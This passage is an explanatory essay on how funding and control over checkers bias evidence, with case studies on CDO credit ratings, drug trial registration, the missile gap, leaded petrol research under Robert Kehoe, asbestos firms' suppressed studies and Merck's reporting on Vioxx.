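Before the financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave their highest grade, AAA, to the top layers of many collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), the kind of layered pools of loans or bonds that AIG insured. An analyst who assumes too little correlation between defaults will underestimate the risk to the top layer.

*Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (Griffin and Tang, 2011) compared two teams at one of the three leading agencies. The ratings team dealt with the banks that issued the CDOs and assigned the initial grade. The surveillance team, which did not have to win business, then monitored each CDO. Both teams used the same model, so differences in their results came from their inputs. The comparison covers 355 CDOs issued between 2002 and 2007 that the surveillance team reviewed within 180 days of the initial rating.

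On average, the surveillance team assumed a default correlation about 15% higher. It rated the underlying assets at least one notch worse in 37% of CDOs and at least one notch better in only 10%. It estimated that a AAA layer should be able to withstand losses about 5% higher. These differences were modest, but they mattered for securities that had only just qualified for the top grade. With the surveillance team's figures, the AAA layer of about one CDO in five failed the agency's own test for that grade.

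CDOs were more likely to lose their AAA grade later if the ratings team had assumed less correlation than the surveillance team. Changes in the underlying assets, the delay between the two reports and the collapse of the mortgage market in 2007 did not appear to explain the gap between the teams. However, the agency itself decides on downgrades, and the surveillance team's reports can prompt them, so downgrades are a weaker test of the estimates than actual losses. Griffin and Tang also found that the agency seemed to ignore the surveillance team's early warnings. The surveillance team's distance from clients may have made its estimates more accurate, but the team had no power to change the grade.

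According to Duflo and colleagues, Strobl and Xia (2011) compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. A general difference in method doesn't easily explain that pattern. The investor-paid ratings may also have been biased, however, because investors who already own a bond may dislike a downgrade.

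A second rating gives investors little protection if the issuer also pays for it. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang found in *Rating Shopping or Catering?* that AAA layers of CDOs rated by both Moody's and Standard & Poor's were more likely to default than those rated by only one of them. This could happen if each agency relaxed its standards to keep up with the other. *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009), by contrast, found that securities with a single rating were more likely to be downgraded, which is what we would expect if issuers looked for the most generous agency. The studies measured different outcomes, and both explanations may be partly right, but under either one the number of ratings is a poor guide to how independent they were.

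### What registration changes in drug trials

Drug companies often pay for trials of their own products. The Cochrane review found that these trials tend to favour the sponsor's product, and that the usual checks of method do not explain why. A checker who looks only at how carefully researchers ran a trial can miss decisions they made beforehand, such as which rival drug to test against and at what dose, or afterwards, such as whether to publish the results.

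Trial registration addresses some of these decisions by having researchers publicly record a trial, and the main outcome it will measure, before they enrol patients. Suppose a company runs 20 trials of a drug that does nothing. At the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, about one will show an effect by chance. If the company publishes only that one, readers will think the drug works. With a register, they can see that 19 other trials existed and ask what happened to them. They can also see if the company replaced a disappointing main outcome with a better-looking one.

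But a company can register a trial that compares its drug with too low a dose of a rival, follow that plan faithfully and still get a misleading result. Registration doesn't make a trial independent, because the sponsor can still design it, choose the researchers and hold the patient data, and nobody has to repeat the measurements. By 2019, leading journals had required registration for more than a decade, yet the great majority of the most cited industry-funded trials from 2019–2022 favoured the sponsor's product. This doesn't prove that registration failed, since successful trials probably attract more citations.

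### The missile gap

In the late 1950s, the US Air Force was competing with the Army and Navy for money, and a large Soviet missile force would strengthen its case for more bombers and missiles. In August 1957, the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could reach the United States. Late that year, Air Force intelligence estimated that the Soviets would have 500 ICBMs in 1960. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, they had deployed two by the end of 1960.

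The American intelligence agencies set out their views in joint National Intelligence Estimates, where any service could record a dissent. These documents were secret at the time but are now largely declassified. They show how many Soviet ICBM launchers each party expected, or thought already existed, in mid-1961:

| Date of estimate | Air Force | CIA or main estimate | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|
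| February 1960 | 185 | 140–200 | About 140 |
| August 1960 | 200 | 150 | 50 |
| June 1961 | At least 120 | 50–100 | A few |
| September 1961 | About 50 | 10–25 | Accepted the main estimate |

The first row comes from the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*. At that point, the Air Force's figure for mid-1961 was within the range the others accepted. The Air Force disagreed much more about later years, for which there was even less evidence. It expected 640 launchers by mid-1963, compared with 350–450 in the main estimate. The figures for August 1960 appear in a CIA memorandum, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

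The services disagreed about how to interpret missing evidence. In August 1960, analysts could not positively identify any operational launch site apart from the test range, according to the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*. The Army's intelligence chief thought that much of the available evidence pointed to a small force, and that dismissing it as insufficient led to "unrealistic over-estimation". His Air Force counterpart reasoned that Soviet leaders wanted military superiority and would build enough missiles to get it. By June 1961, he was also arguing that Soviet secrecy and poor American coverage could be hiding many launchers, according to the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). Both arguments were reasonable, but the Air Force's was hard to refute without searching most of the Soviet Union.

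Satellites made that search possible. Bird and Bird report in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a history published by the CIA, that the first fully successful spy satellite, in August 1960, returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 flights by U-2 spy planes. Over the following year, more satellites photographed suspected launch sites and showed that many were either not launch sites or barely under construction. Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, also reported in the spring of 1961 that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was bluffing about his missiles.

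By September 1961, the main estimate had fallen to 10–25 launchers. The Air Force still disagreed, according to the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), but it had cut its figure from at least 120 to about 50 in three months. Even the service with the most to gain from a high estimate had lowered its figure because of the new evidence. The State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963) concluded that the Soviets had deployed their first type of ICBM on only four launchers, all at one site. So even 10 was probably too high for 1961, unless launchers at the test range made up the difference.

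The forecasts for later years were even further off. In August 1960, the Air Force expected 700 launchers by mid-1963, the CIA's director 400, and the Army and Navy 200. In October 1963, American intelligence put the number in operation at 105 to 120, not counting about 15 at the test range. Part of the error was bad luck, because the Soviets interrupted their building programme in 1962, probably for technical reasons.

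The order of the estimates fits the services' budget interests, since the Army and Navy had reason to play down a threat that would bring money to the Air Force. But those interests don't explain everything, because all the estimates of August 1960 were too high, including the CIA's, and Khrushchev had worked hard to deceive everyone. The pattern also doesn't show that the Air Force was lying. In a recorded conversation quoted in the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, Robert McNamara, President Kennedy's defence secretary, blamed the myth on "emotionally guided but nonetheless patriotic individuals in the Pentagon". If he was right, their error came from motivated reasoning, and a penalty for lying would not have corrected it. Photographs could correct it because they gave everyone the same new evidence.

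### What makes a check independent

Whoever selects the checker can bias the result without bribing anyone. If ten honest auditors differ in strictness and a plant may choose among them, it will tend to choose the most lenient. Random assignment prevents this. Gujarat's old system required plants to change auditors every few years, but such a rule prevents it only partly, because the plant still picks the next auditor.

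An auditor's accuracy depends on who pays and how much. An auditor paid from a central fund doesn't need to please the plant, but any auditor will guess if the fee is too low to cover the measurements.

Whoever can dismiss a checker can also withhold future work, promotion or access. An engineer employed by an aircraft manufacturer to certify its planes on the regulator's behalf may fear for their career there, and an outside evaluator of an AI system may depend on its developer for permission to test the next one. Reformers have often left this power in place. After a series of accounting scandals, the United States created a body in 2002 to oversee the auditors of public companies. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator, wanted to require companies to change auditors periodically, but Duflo and colleagues note that the reform did not include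 this requirement.

A check is also stronger if the checker repeats the raw measurements. Gujarat's engineering colleges took new samples of air and water, so they could detect invented numbers. The rating agency's surveillance team updated the inputs but ran the same model, so it would have missed any flaw in the model. Someone who only reads the finished report can find inconsistencies but is unlikely to notice that a figure is false. Independence also cannot make up for a lack of data. Before the satellites, the Army, Navy, Air Force and CIA were free to disagree, and they produced a wide range of wrong answers.

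Publishing the results matters most when the people who receive them have reasons to ignore them. The rating agency could overlook its surveillance team's warnings because it also decided whether to act on them. In Gujarat, the audit reports went to the plant and to a regulator that could shut it down, and pollution fell without publicity. The satellite photographs corrected the secret estimates while the photographs were still secret, but citizens who wanted to know whether the missile gap was real had to trust the government.

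## Leaded petrol: what happens when one side holds the exposure data

The lead industry had almost all the data in the dispute over leaded petrol, unlike the missile gap dispute, in which everyone lacked data until the satellites flew. For about 40 years, the industry paid for most research on lead and health, and Robert Kehoe, the physician who directed that research, assured the public that the exhaust was harmless.

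### The refinery deaths

In December 1921, researchers at General Motors (GM) found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead in a gallon of petrol prevented engine knock, which happens when fuel burns too quickly. Lead was a known poison. A year later, the US Surgeon General asked whether the makers had considered the danger to the public. Thomas Midgley, who had led the research, replied that they had thought about it seriously but had no experimental data. Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923.

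GM then paid the US Bureau of Mines to test the exhaust on animals. According to *A 'Gift of God'?* (1985), by the historians Rosner and Markowitz, GM asked the bureau not to give progress reports to the press. In August 1924, the Ethyl Corporation, which GM and its partners had just set up to sell the additive, also asked for the right to approve any paper before publication, and the bureau agreed.

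In the last week of October 1924, five of the 49 workers who made tetraethyl lead at a Standard Oil plant in Bayway, New Jersey, died. Another 35 had tremors, hallucinations or other signs of severe poisoning. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned leaded petrol. The day after the fifth death, the Bureau of Mines released preliminary findings from its animal tests, concluding that the danger to the public was remote. Critics, including Alice Hamilton of Harvard, a leading authority on industrial lead poisoning, objected that the bureau had kept the animals' cages well ventilated and free of lead dust (Kovarik 2005, *How a Classic Occupational Disease Became an International Public Health Disaster*).

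### The 1925 conference and Kehoe's rule

On 20 May 1925, the Surgeon General brought together industry, trade unions and public health experts in Washington. Everyone agreed that the factory deaths had to stop, but they disagreed about whether the exhaust was dangerous. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before anyone noticed. He wanted manufacturers to prove such a substance harmless before selling it.

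Kehoe, whom GM had hired a year earlier, replied that the company would stop selling leaded petrol at once if anyone showed "an actual hazard". Until then, he argued, nobody should discard such a useful material on the basis of opinion. The critics had little evidence to offer. Most of the data at the conference came from the companies or from the study they had paid for, as Nriagu (1998) notes in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*.

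Ethyl suspended sales while a committee of university scientists investigated. They examined 252 men in Ohio, of whom 134 drove cars that ran on leaded petrol or worked in garages and filling stations that handled it. After seven months, the committee found "no good grounds" for a ban. It also warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease, and urged Congress to pay for further studies under the Surgeon General. The Public Health Service instead took Kehoe's advice to let the industry pay for them.

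The committee's study could not have ruled out a serious risk. Even if none of the 134 exposed men had lead poisoning, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit on the true rate of about 2.2%, or 22,000 cases per million people with similar exposure. The study also included no children and no one exposed for decades.

The committee also relied on Ethyl to measure the exhaust. Ethyl's laboratory found only 30% of the petrol's lead in the exhaust and concluded that the rest must have stayed in the engine. Using these figures, one committee member estimated that traffic would add about 0.02 micrograms of lead to each cubic metre of air. By the 1960s, city air contained more than 1 microgram per cubic metre, over 50 times as much, although part of the difference came from growth in traffic.

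### Why the rule rewards whoever controls the research

Under Kehoe's rule, a product stays on sale until someone proves it harmful. Nriagu, drawing on Alan Loeb's work, points out that Ethyl benefited either way. If leaded petrol was safe, the company was right to sell it. If it was harmful, proof would take a long time, and the company could keep selling it while the public bore the harm.

A manufacturer that controls research funding can keep a harmful product on sale much longer, even if nobody falsifies a result. Suppose well-funded independent scientists would have a 20% chance each year of proving that a product is harmful. It would stay on sale for five years on average. If the manufacturer controlled the funding and the chance fell to 2%, the average would rise to 50 years. If the company had to prove safety before selling the product, it would lose sales every year the question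 stayed open, so it would have a reason to pay for research that could settle it. It would also have a reason to slant that research, so someone independent would still have to check the results.

The rule can also mislead honest experts, who can easily mistake a lack of proof of harm for evidence of safety. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 50% chance that a product is harmful, and a weak study would detect the harm only one time in ten. If the study finds nothing, the expert's estimate should fall only to about 47%. Yet newspapers and others widely reported the committee's cautious finding as showing that leaded petrol was safe.

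Defenders of leaded petrol objected to reversing the burden of proof. In a 1975 comment that Nriagu quotes, J. F. Cole argued that nobody can prove a substance absolutely safe, and that society would suffer if ignorance justified strict limits. This is a good argument against demanding certainty, but it doesn't justify leaving the research to the seller.

The lead industry built and equipped Kehoe's laboratory at the University of Cincinnati and financed most of his research. It also paid his salary, apart from one dollar a year from the university. Kehoe was also Ethyl's medical director. He described the laboratory as the only source of new information on safety standards for lead. Industry-funded research tends to favour the sponsor, and this field had hardly any other research to compare it with.

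### Typical levels mistaken for natural ones

Kehoe argued that people naturally absorb some lead, that the body gets rid of it, and that it does no harm below a certain threshold. He thought the public's exposure was far below that threshold. In his experiments, volunteers ate or breathed measured amounts of lead for months or years, and he concluded that their intake and elimination usually balanced out. He put the threshold for poisoning in adults at 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood (µg/dL).

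Kehoe's evidence that lead in the body was natural came from people he believed to be unexposed. He first tested workers at GM's Dayton plant who did not handle tetraethyl lead, and found lead in their bodies. Critics objected that the plant was contaminated, so he went to a village outside Mexico City and found lead there too. But the villagers cooked in and ate from pottery that contained lead. Needleman (1998) reports in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* that Kehoe had measured lead in the dishes but dismissed it as an explanation.

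A contaminated comparison group can hide almost all of an effect. Suppose people would naturally carry 1 unit of lead, the supposedly unexposed group carries 100, and petrol workers carry 150. The workers seem to have only 50% more lead than normal, but they have 150 times the natural amount. Contaminated laboratories distort the comparison further by adding lead to every sample.

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), noticed lead pollution while trying to measure the age of the Earth. Uranium decays into lead, so he needed precise measurements of lead in meteorites, but lead from the air, his chemicals and even his own hair kept contaminating the samples. He built a laboratory with filtered air and purified water to keep it out. He then realised that the same lead was in everyone else's surroundings.

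In a 1965 paper, Patterson used geochemical evidence to estimate how much lead the environment contained before industry. He put the natural level in air at about 0.0005 micrograms per cubic metre, so city air with more than 1 microgram had at least 2,000 times as much. He estimated that Americans had at least 100 times the natural amount in their bodies. The levels Kehoe called normal were therefore typical only of people exposed to industrial lead. Later work on Greenland ice and ancient human remains supported Patterson's conclusion that modern levels were far above natural ones.

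Patterson also argued that Americans were suffering from chronic lead exposure, and that poisoning was the extreme end of a continuous range of effects. His measurements were weaker evidence for this claim, since they showed how much lead people carried but not what it did to them. But they removed the main reason for assuming that typical levels were harmless. Kehoe thought people had adapted to lead. Patterson replied that people had lived with high levels for only a few thousand years, which was too short for evolution to protect them.

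### Two witnesses before the Senate

In June 1966, both men testified to a Senate subcommittee led by Edmund Muskie. Kehoe said there was no evidence that leaded petrol endangered public health. When Muskie asked whether he was certain, he replied that he had "more experience in this field than anyone else alive". He also testified that lead in Cincinnati's air had not increased despite decades of growing traffic, and he credited this to cleaner coal. Needleman points out that the earlier samples had come more often from industrial sites, which may be enough to explain the decline.

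Patterson testified a week later. He pointed to figures on the back of the page of data Kehoe had quoted. They came from a separate national monitoring network and showed that lead in Cincinnati's air had risen. He also told the senators that public health agencies should not work with the lead industry to decide whether its products were dangerous.

In a 1992 letter to Needleman, Patterson said he had suffered for his views. By his account, visitors from Ethyl offered him research money after the 1965 paper, in the hope of favourable results. He refused, and then lost a long-standing contract with the Public Health Service and a large one with the American Petroleum Institute. Some Caltech trustees also tried to have him dismissed. The timing alone doesn't prove that the funders were punishing him. But he had oil industry money to lose, so his warning was more credible than a reassurance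 from Ethyl's medical director.

Industry influence continued after the hearings. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) paid the National Academy of Sciences to assess airborne lead. Needleman reports that the panel left out Patterson and other scientists worried about lead, and had a DuPont scientist draft two important sections. The 1972 report found no evidence of harm at low levels. According to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*, the EPA chose not to rely on the report because of its contributors' ties to industry.

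### Children's teeth and national blood surveys

Herbert Needleman, a psychiatrist and paediatrician, wanted to know whether lead harmed children who had no obvious symptoms. He measured lead in baby teeth, which store it for years, because blood tests mainly show recent exposure. Between 1975 and 1978, he and his colleagues collected teeth from more than 2,100 first and second graders in Chelsea and Somerville, Massachusetts. They compared 58 children whose teeth contained at least 27 parts per million of lead with 100 children whose teeth contained less than 5.1, according to the public health blog The Pump Handle.

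Needleman and his colleagues reported in *Deficits in psychologic and classroom performance of children* (1979) that the children with more lead in their teeth did significantly worse on tests of intelligence, attention and language processing, and that none of 39 other variables explained the differences. Teachers had also rated the classroom behaviour of all 2,146 children whose teeth the researchers analysed, and they reported problems more often the more lead a child had. That pattern is hard to reconcile with the view that lead harms only severely poisoned children. But families with more lead in their homes may differ in ways that no list of variables captures, so other researchers needed to repeat the work.

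Evidence on petrol itself came from the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey, which measured blood lead in a national sample of Americans. As refiners reduced the lead in petrol, the average fell 40%, from 15 µg/dL in 1976 to 9 in 1980, according to *Lead Poisoning* (Lanphear, Navas-Acien and Bellinger, 2024). Kehoe had estimated that people might breathe in as little as one-twentieth as much lead as they ate and drank. But lead from exhaust also settled on soil and as dust, where children could swallow it. If people had taken in petrol lead only by breathing, the reductions could hardly have caused such a large fall.

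The decline continued, and the share of Americans with at least 10 µg/dL of lead in their blood fell from 77.8% in 1976–1980 to 4.4% in 1988–1991, according to *Health hazards of China's lead-acid battery industry*. The US also banned lead in household paint and plumbing over that longer period, so removing it from petrol was not the only cause. Similar declines in other countries that phased out leaded petrol strengthen the case that removing the lead was a major cause.

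The US phase-out began in 1973, before Needleman published his study, when the EPA ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol gradually. Carmakers also needed unleaded fuel because lead would ruin their new catalytic converters. Although Kehoe had promised that distribution would stop once anyone showed a hazard, Ethyl sued to keep lead in petrol. It won in 1974, but the full appeals court reversed that decision in 1976, in effect rejecting Kehoe's rule by holding that the EPA did not have to prove actual harm before acting.

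### The attacks on Needleman

Claire Ernhart, a psychologist, objected that Needleman had left about 100 children out of his final results and had not adequately accounted for other influences on intelligence. Education Week (1992) reported that she acknowledged receiving about $60,000 a year in research money for about six years from a group with links to the lead industry. An EPA advisory panel dismissed accusations against Needleman in the 1980s, but in 1991 the National Institutes of Health asked his university to investigate. Kovarik traces the idea for that inquiry to a law firm that represented Ethyl.

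The university's panel found no fabrication or plagiarism. It did say he had lacked rigour in choosing which children to include, and it called his statistical model questionable, according to Newsweek's *Lead Lies and Data Tape*. Some critics said that lead's effect on intelligence would disappear if he adjusted for the children's ages. In 1994, after a three-year investigation, the federal Office of Research Integrity concluded that his published accounts contained errors but that he was not guilty of misconduct, according to Education Week's *Health Column* (1994).

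Kovarik calls this outcome a vindication, which is too generous to the original paper. Ernhart's funding was a reason to check her objections carefully, but it did not make them wrong. Better evidence came from other researchers. Lanphear and colleagues describe a pooled analysis of seven studies that followed children over time. An increase in blood lead from 1 to 30 µg/dL was associated with a loss of nine IQ points, and six of those points came with the first 10 µg/dL. Most of the loss therefore occurred far below Kehoe's threshold.

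### Whether Kehoe believed what he said

Nriagu presents Kehoe's rule as a defensive strategy and writes that Kehoe knew his promise to withdraw the product "carried no weight", but cites no private document that shows this. Needleman's account is more consistent with sincere error. He writes that Kehoe and others "completely missed" the difference between typical and natural levels because their laboratories and comparison groups were contaminated.

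A letter from 1965 supports that reading. When a journal asked Kehoe to review Patterson's paper, he called Patterson "woefully ignorant" but recommended publication, partly because he expected publication to expose the paper's faults. If he had known that Patterson was right, he would more likely have advised the editor to reject the paper. He was as confident in private as he was in his testimony to the Senate a year later.

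His errors nevertheless favoured his sponsors. Midgley had argued from the start that everyone takes in and eliminates lead, so the company already had this theory when Kehoe began testing it. Kehoe then dismissed the Mexican dishes and overlooked the change in where the Cincinnati samples came from. Motivated reasoning would explain these mistakes without deliberate deception, though some of his omissions may have been deliberate.

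Needleman was not a neutral judge of Kehoe. The industry had attacked Needleman's research, he admired Patterson personally, and his account of Patterson's lost funding relies on a letter from his friend. Nriagu also sided firmly with Patterson. But Needleman quotes Kehoe's letter and testimony at length, so readers can judge Kehoe's words for themselves.

Private letters are stronger evidence of concealment by other experts. Emery Hayhurst of the Ohio Department of Health secretly advised Ethyl while also advising a workers' health group that opposed leaded petrol. He wrote of "complete safety" in an unsigned editorial for the *American Journal of Public Health*. Yet he told a government colleague that he could agree that lead should not be in the human body, but feared that restrictions on that basis would hold back progress. Frederick Flinn of Columbia University, who studied the additive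 for Ethyl, wrote confidentially that he was convinced there was some hazard.

The companies also misrepresented the alternatives. In April 1925, Midgley said that tetraethyl lead was the only material available to produce the required results, although he had written three years earlier that alcohol and benzene were known to reduce knock. This false claim about the product's benefits made a ban seem like a greater loss, which made it easier to demand strong proof of harm.

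### The harm since, and the industry now

Lanphear and colleagues report that in 2019 lead from all sources accounted for 5.5 million deaths from cardiovascular disease worldwide and the loss of 765 million IQ points among children. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* puts the economic loss from childhood exposure at more than $3.4 trillion a year. These are population estimates, not counts of identified victims, and they include lead from paint, batteries and industry as well as lead left in soil by petrol.

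Global lead production rose by 75% between 2001 and 2017, according to Perry Gottesfeld's opinion article *The Lead Industry's Continuing Influence and Its Consequences* (Undark, 2023). Gottesfeld, who runs an organisation that campaigns against lead poisoning, accuses the industry of hiring firms to reanalyse important studies and funding academics who favour its positions. He also reports that a foundation set up by Clarios, the largest maker of lead batteries, gave millions of dollars to UNICEF and the charity Pure Earth. The two organisations then published a report that, in his view, blamed informal recyclers while playing down the need to regulate large factories. The industry's trade association says it promotes the safe and responsible use of lead. Gottesfeld's work gives him a stake in raising the alarm, and the donations alone do not show that the report was wrong. People who doubt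 either side can now compare its claims with independent measurements of lead in children's blood, which Kehoe's critics could not do in 1925.

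## Asbestos and Vioxx: firms whose own studies showed the harm

Unlike the lead companies, whose funded research mostly reassured them, asbestos manufacturers and Merck, the maker of the painkiller Vioxx, paid for research that gave them reason to worry. People inside these firms had evidence of harm that workers, doctors and patients lacked, and the firms withheld some of it for years. We know this mainly because lawyers suing the companies obtained their internal documents.

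### Letters between asbestos executives

Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that resists fire. Its dust can cause asbestosis (scarring of the lungs), lung cancer, and mesothelioma (a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen). American life insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers by 1918, and by 1930 British studies had strongly linked the dust to lung disease.

Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos manufacturer, admitted in court that it knew by the early 1930s that heavily exposed workers were developing asbestosis. In December 1933, senior staff from Johns-Manville and another manufacturer, Raybestos-Manhattan, met to discuss how the industry might reduce the risk to employees. According to the New Jersey Superior Court Appellate Division's *Fischer v. Johns-Manville Corp* (1984), the minutes of that meeting included an endorsement of "our past policy of keeping this matter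 confidential".

In 1935, the editor of the trade magazine *Asbestos* wrote to Sumner Simpson, the president of Raybestos. He had asked her not to print articles about asbestosis, and she suggested it might be time for a favourable one about the industry's efforts to reduce the risk. Simpson forwarded her letter to Vandiver Brown, Johns-Manville's secretary, and commented that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are". Brown agreed that their interests were "best served by having asbestosis receive the minimum of publicity". In 1941, Brown told Simpson that he expected the editor to drop a review of a book that apparently linked asbestos to lung disease.

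The letters show that both men wanted to keep asbestosis out of the magazine, but it is less clear from them how dangerous the men thought asbestos was. Brown added that if the editor did publish something, she should use American data, because Dr Anthony Lanza of the insurer Metropolitan Life had told him that American cases were considerably milder than English and South African ones. Brown may have believed this, since he had heard it from an expert.

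Specialists knew about asbestosis. From 1937, a research foundation sent Johns-Manville monthly digests of medical articles, and 11 of the articles, published between 1936 and 1941, described the danger to the lungs. The workers who handled asbestos did not have this information. James Fischer, whose lawsuit brought the letters before the New Jersey court, worked with asbestos from 1938 to 1942 without a mask or a warning, and his lung disease appeared in 1977. Calhoun and Hiller's *Coping with Insidious Injuries* cites evidence that Johns-Manville was still not warning employees about the dust in the 1960s, and that it did not tell workers when medical examinations showed signs of disease.

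### The Saranac Laboratory's mice

The asbestos companies also paid for research at the Saranac Laboratory in New York State. In 1936, Simpson wrote that it would be good to send the findings to doctors, "providing it is of the right type and would not injure our companies". The agreement that followed let the funders decide whether, how fully and in what form to publish the results, and required their approval of any manuscript. Under a contract like this, the published evidence as a whole can be misleading even if every published experiment is accurate.

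The laboratory's director, Le Roy Gardner, had mice breathe chrysotile, the most widely used kind of asbestos, for up to two years. In 1943, he told Johns-Manville that 81.8% of them had developed tumours. That was 9 of the 11 mice, and the rate was about six times what he usually saw in such mice. Gardner did not have the sponsors' permission to publish, according to *Chronology of Asbestos Cancer Discoveries* (Schepers, 1995). Gerrit Schepers, who later ran the laboratory, printed Gardner's handwritten notes on each mouse.

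According to the notes, one mouse had a lung cancer that had spread to the liver and spleen, and three others had only small benign growths. Gardner put question marks beside some of his diagnoses. He had no unexposed mice kept at the same time for comparison, and he wanted to repeat the work with a strain less prone to cancer. Another researcher, Enterline, suggested in 1993 that Gardner had seen only benign tumours of a kind that mice develop anyway. Schepers replies that Gardner was a careful pathologist, and that wanting to repeat an experiment doesn't mean disbelieving it. The slides have disappeared, so nobody can re-examine the tumours to settle the matter.

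Gardner died in 1946, and two years later the sponsors reviewed a report on his experiments. One sponsor, Keasbey & Mattison (1948), wrote to Brown that the report belonged to those who had paid for it. The company called the tumour results "inconclusive" and wanted the entire paragraph on them deleted. The paper the laboratory's scientists published in 1951 did not mention the tumours.

"Inconclusive" was a fair description of a result from 11 mice without a comparison group. But the laboratory should have published the result with a warning and run a better experiment. Deleting the paragraph kept outside scientists from knowing there was anything to test. In 1951 the laboratory began a larger experiment, comparing 179 exposed mice with 181 others. After 14 months, 9.5% of the exposed mice and 5.5% of the others had tumours, a difference that could be due to chance. Schepers reports that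 by the time all the mice had died, the risk was 5.7 times as high in the exposed group. Nobody published that result either. The final figure depends on his account because his predecessor had taken the slides and records to another university.

The industry also held evidence about people. In 1949, Schepers found a file at the laboratory on 11 Quebec asbestos workers, nine with lung cancer and two with mesothelioma. When he mentioned them to two company doctors in Quebec, they were astonished. They knew of only six lung cancers among about 6,000 workers and didn't think their asbestos caused cancer. But the doctors looked after only current employees, the group least likely to show these cancers, which usually take decades to appear. The mining association's lawyer had been collecting cases among men who fell ill after they retired, so the doctors were badly informed even though they had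 access to internal data.

### How clear the early evidence of cancer was

Historians disagree about how much difference the companies' secrecy made. Lilienfeld (1991), in *The silence*, argues that the asbestos industry and many of its insurers systematically developed information about cancer and then suppressed it. He concludes that the resulting delay in warnings exposed millions of workers and that hundreds of thousands died. *Dust diseases and the legacy of corporate manipulation of science and law* goes further and denies there was ever a legitimate scientific debate about the link between asbestos and cancer. Both works accuse insurers of taking part, though insurers might be expected to profit from knowing which workers would die early.

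In *Rejoinder*, Bartrip defends the British regulators and manufacturers of the same period. Britain introduced dust controls for asbestos factories in 1931, soon after doctors had recognised a definite hazard, and leading specialists thought for decades that the controls were working. Nobody proved that asbestos caused mesothelioma until the 1960s. He thinks critics show hindsight bias by blaming people in the 1930s for not knowing what researchers discovered 30 years later. Bartrip acknowledges that the asbestos company Turner & Newall gave him support and unrestricted access to its archive, so he too had a tie to one side. His argument concerns Britain, and it doesn't explain why American executives wanted less publicity for a disease they already knew about.

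*Pott and the prospects for prevention* describes how slowly the published evidence on lung cancer built up. In 1935, two American doctors reported a single case in a man with asbestosis, which drew little attention. In 1949, a British factory inspector reported lung cancer in 13.2% of post-mortems on people with asbestosis, compared with 1.3% for silicosis, another dust disease. Proof came in 1955, when the epidemiologist Richard Doll found that men heavily exposed at one factory had died of lung cancer at ten times the normal rate. German scientists had moved faster. *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer* reports that they had produced lung tumours in mice with chrysotile, and that from 1943 the German government compensated workers with asbestosis who developed lung cancer.

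Bartrip is therefore right that the cancer risk was much less certain in the 1930s than the asbestosis risk. The case against the American companies is stronger for the 1940s. Gardner's mouse experiments and the Quebec file did not prove that chrysotile caused cancer, but together with the German work, they would have given independent scientists good reason to investigate the question several years before Doll answered it.

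### VIGOR and the naproxen argument

Merck began selling Vioxx (rofecoxib) in 1999 as a painkiller that would do less damage to the stomach than older drugs. It tested this in the VIGOR trial, which gave Vioxx to about 4,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis and an older painkiller, naproxen, to another 4,000. Claire Bombardier and colleagues published the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in November 2000. Patients on Vioxx had about half as many serious stomach problems but more heart attacks. The full data showed 20 heart attacks with Vioxx and 4 with naproxen.

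Merck argued that naproxen had prevented heart attacks and that Vioxx had not caused any. Naproxen makes blood less likely to clot, as aspirin does, so the idea was plausible. The VIGOR trial had no placebo group, because doctors could hardly leave people with painful arthritis untreated for months, so it could not test this explanation.

Naproxen would have had to prevent 80% of heart attacks to account for the whole difference between 20 and 4. Trials of aspirin have usually found a reduction of about a quarter to a third. If naproxen prevented 30%, the 4 heart attacks in its group imply that about 6 would have happened without it, so Vioxx would still have more than tripled the number. But these numbers are small, and chance could have exaggerated the gap. The true ratio might have been as low as 1.7, in which case naproxen would have had to prevent only about 40%. An expert at Merck could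 honestly have thought in 2000 that naproxen explained much of the result, though that explanation also suited the company.

The published paper counted only 17 of the 20 heart attacks in the Vioxx group. The other three came after Merck's cut-off date for heart problems, which was a month earlier than its cut-off for stomach problems. In 2005 the journal's editors publicly objected that leaving them out made the drug look safer. The omission misled doctors who read the journal, but it did not mislead the regulator, because Merck had given it the full figures.

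### Two counts of the deaths

Merck was also testing whether Vioxx could prevent or slow Alzheimer's disease. These trials compared the drug with a placebo, so naproxen could not explain any difference between the groups. *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease* (Psaty and Kronmal, 2008) uses internal documents from lawsuits to compare what Merck calculated about deaths in two of the trials with what it reported. The treatment trial followed 692 patients with Alzheimer's for a year, and the prevention trial followed 1,457 older people with mild memory and thinking problems for up to four years.

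A Merck statistician summarised the deaths in a memorandum dated 8 April 2001, when the treatment trial had finished and the prevention trial was still running. Of the 1,069 patients assigned to Vioxx, 34 had died, compared with 12 of the 1,078 assigned to the placebo. After adjustment for age and sex, patients in the Vioxx group were dying at about three times the rate of the others (hazard ratio 2.99). The 95% interval ran from 1.55 to 5.77, so even the low end implied an increase of more than half. Each trial also showed a significant increase when analysed separately.

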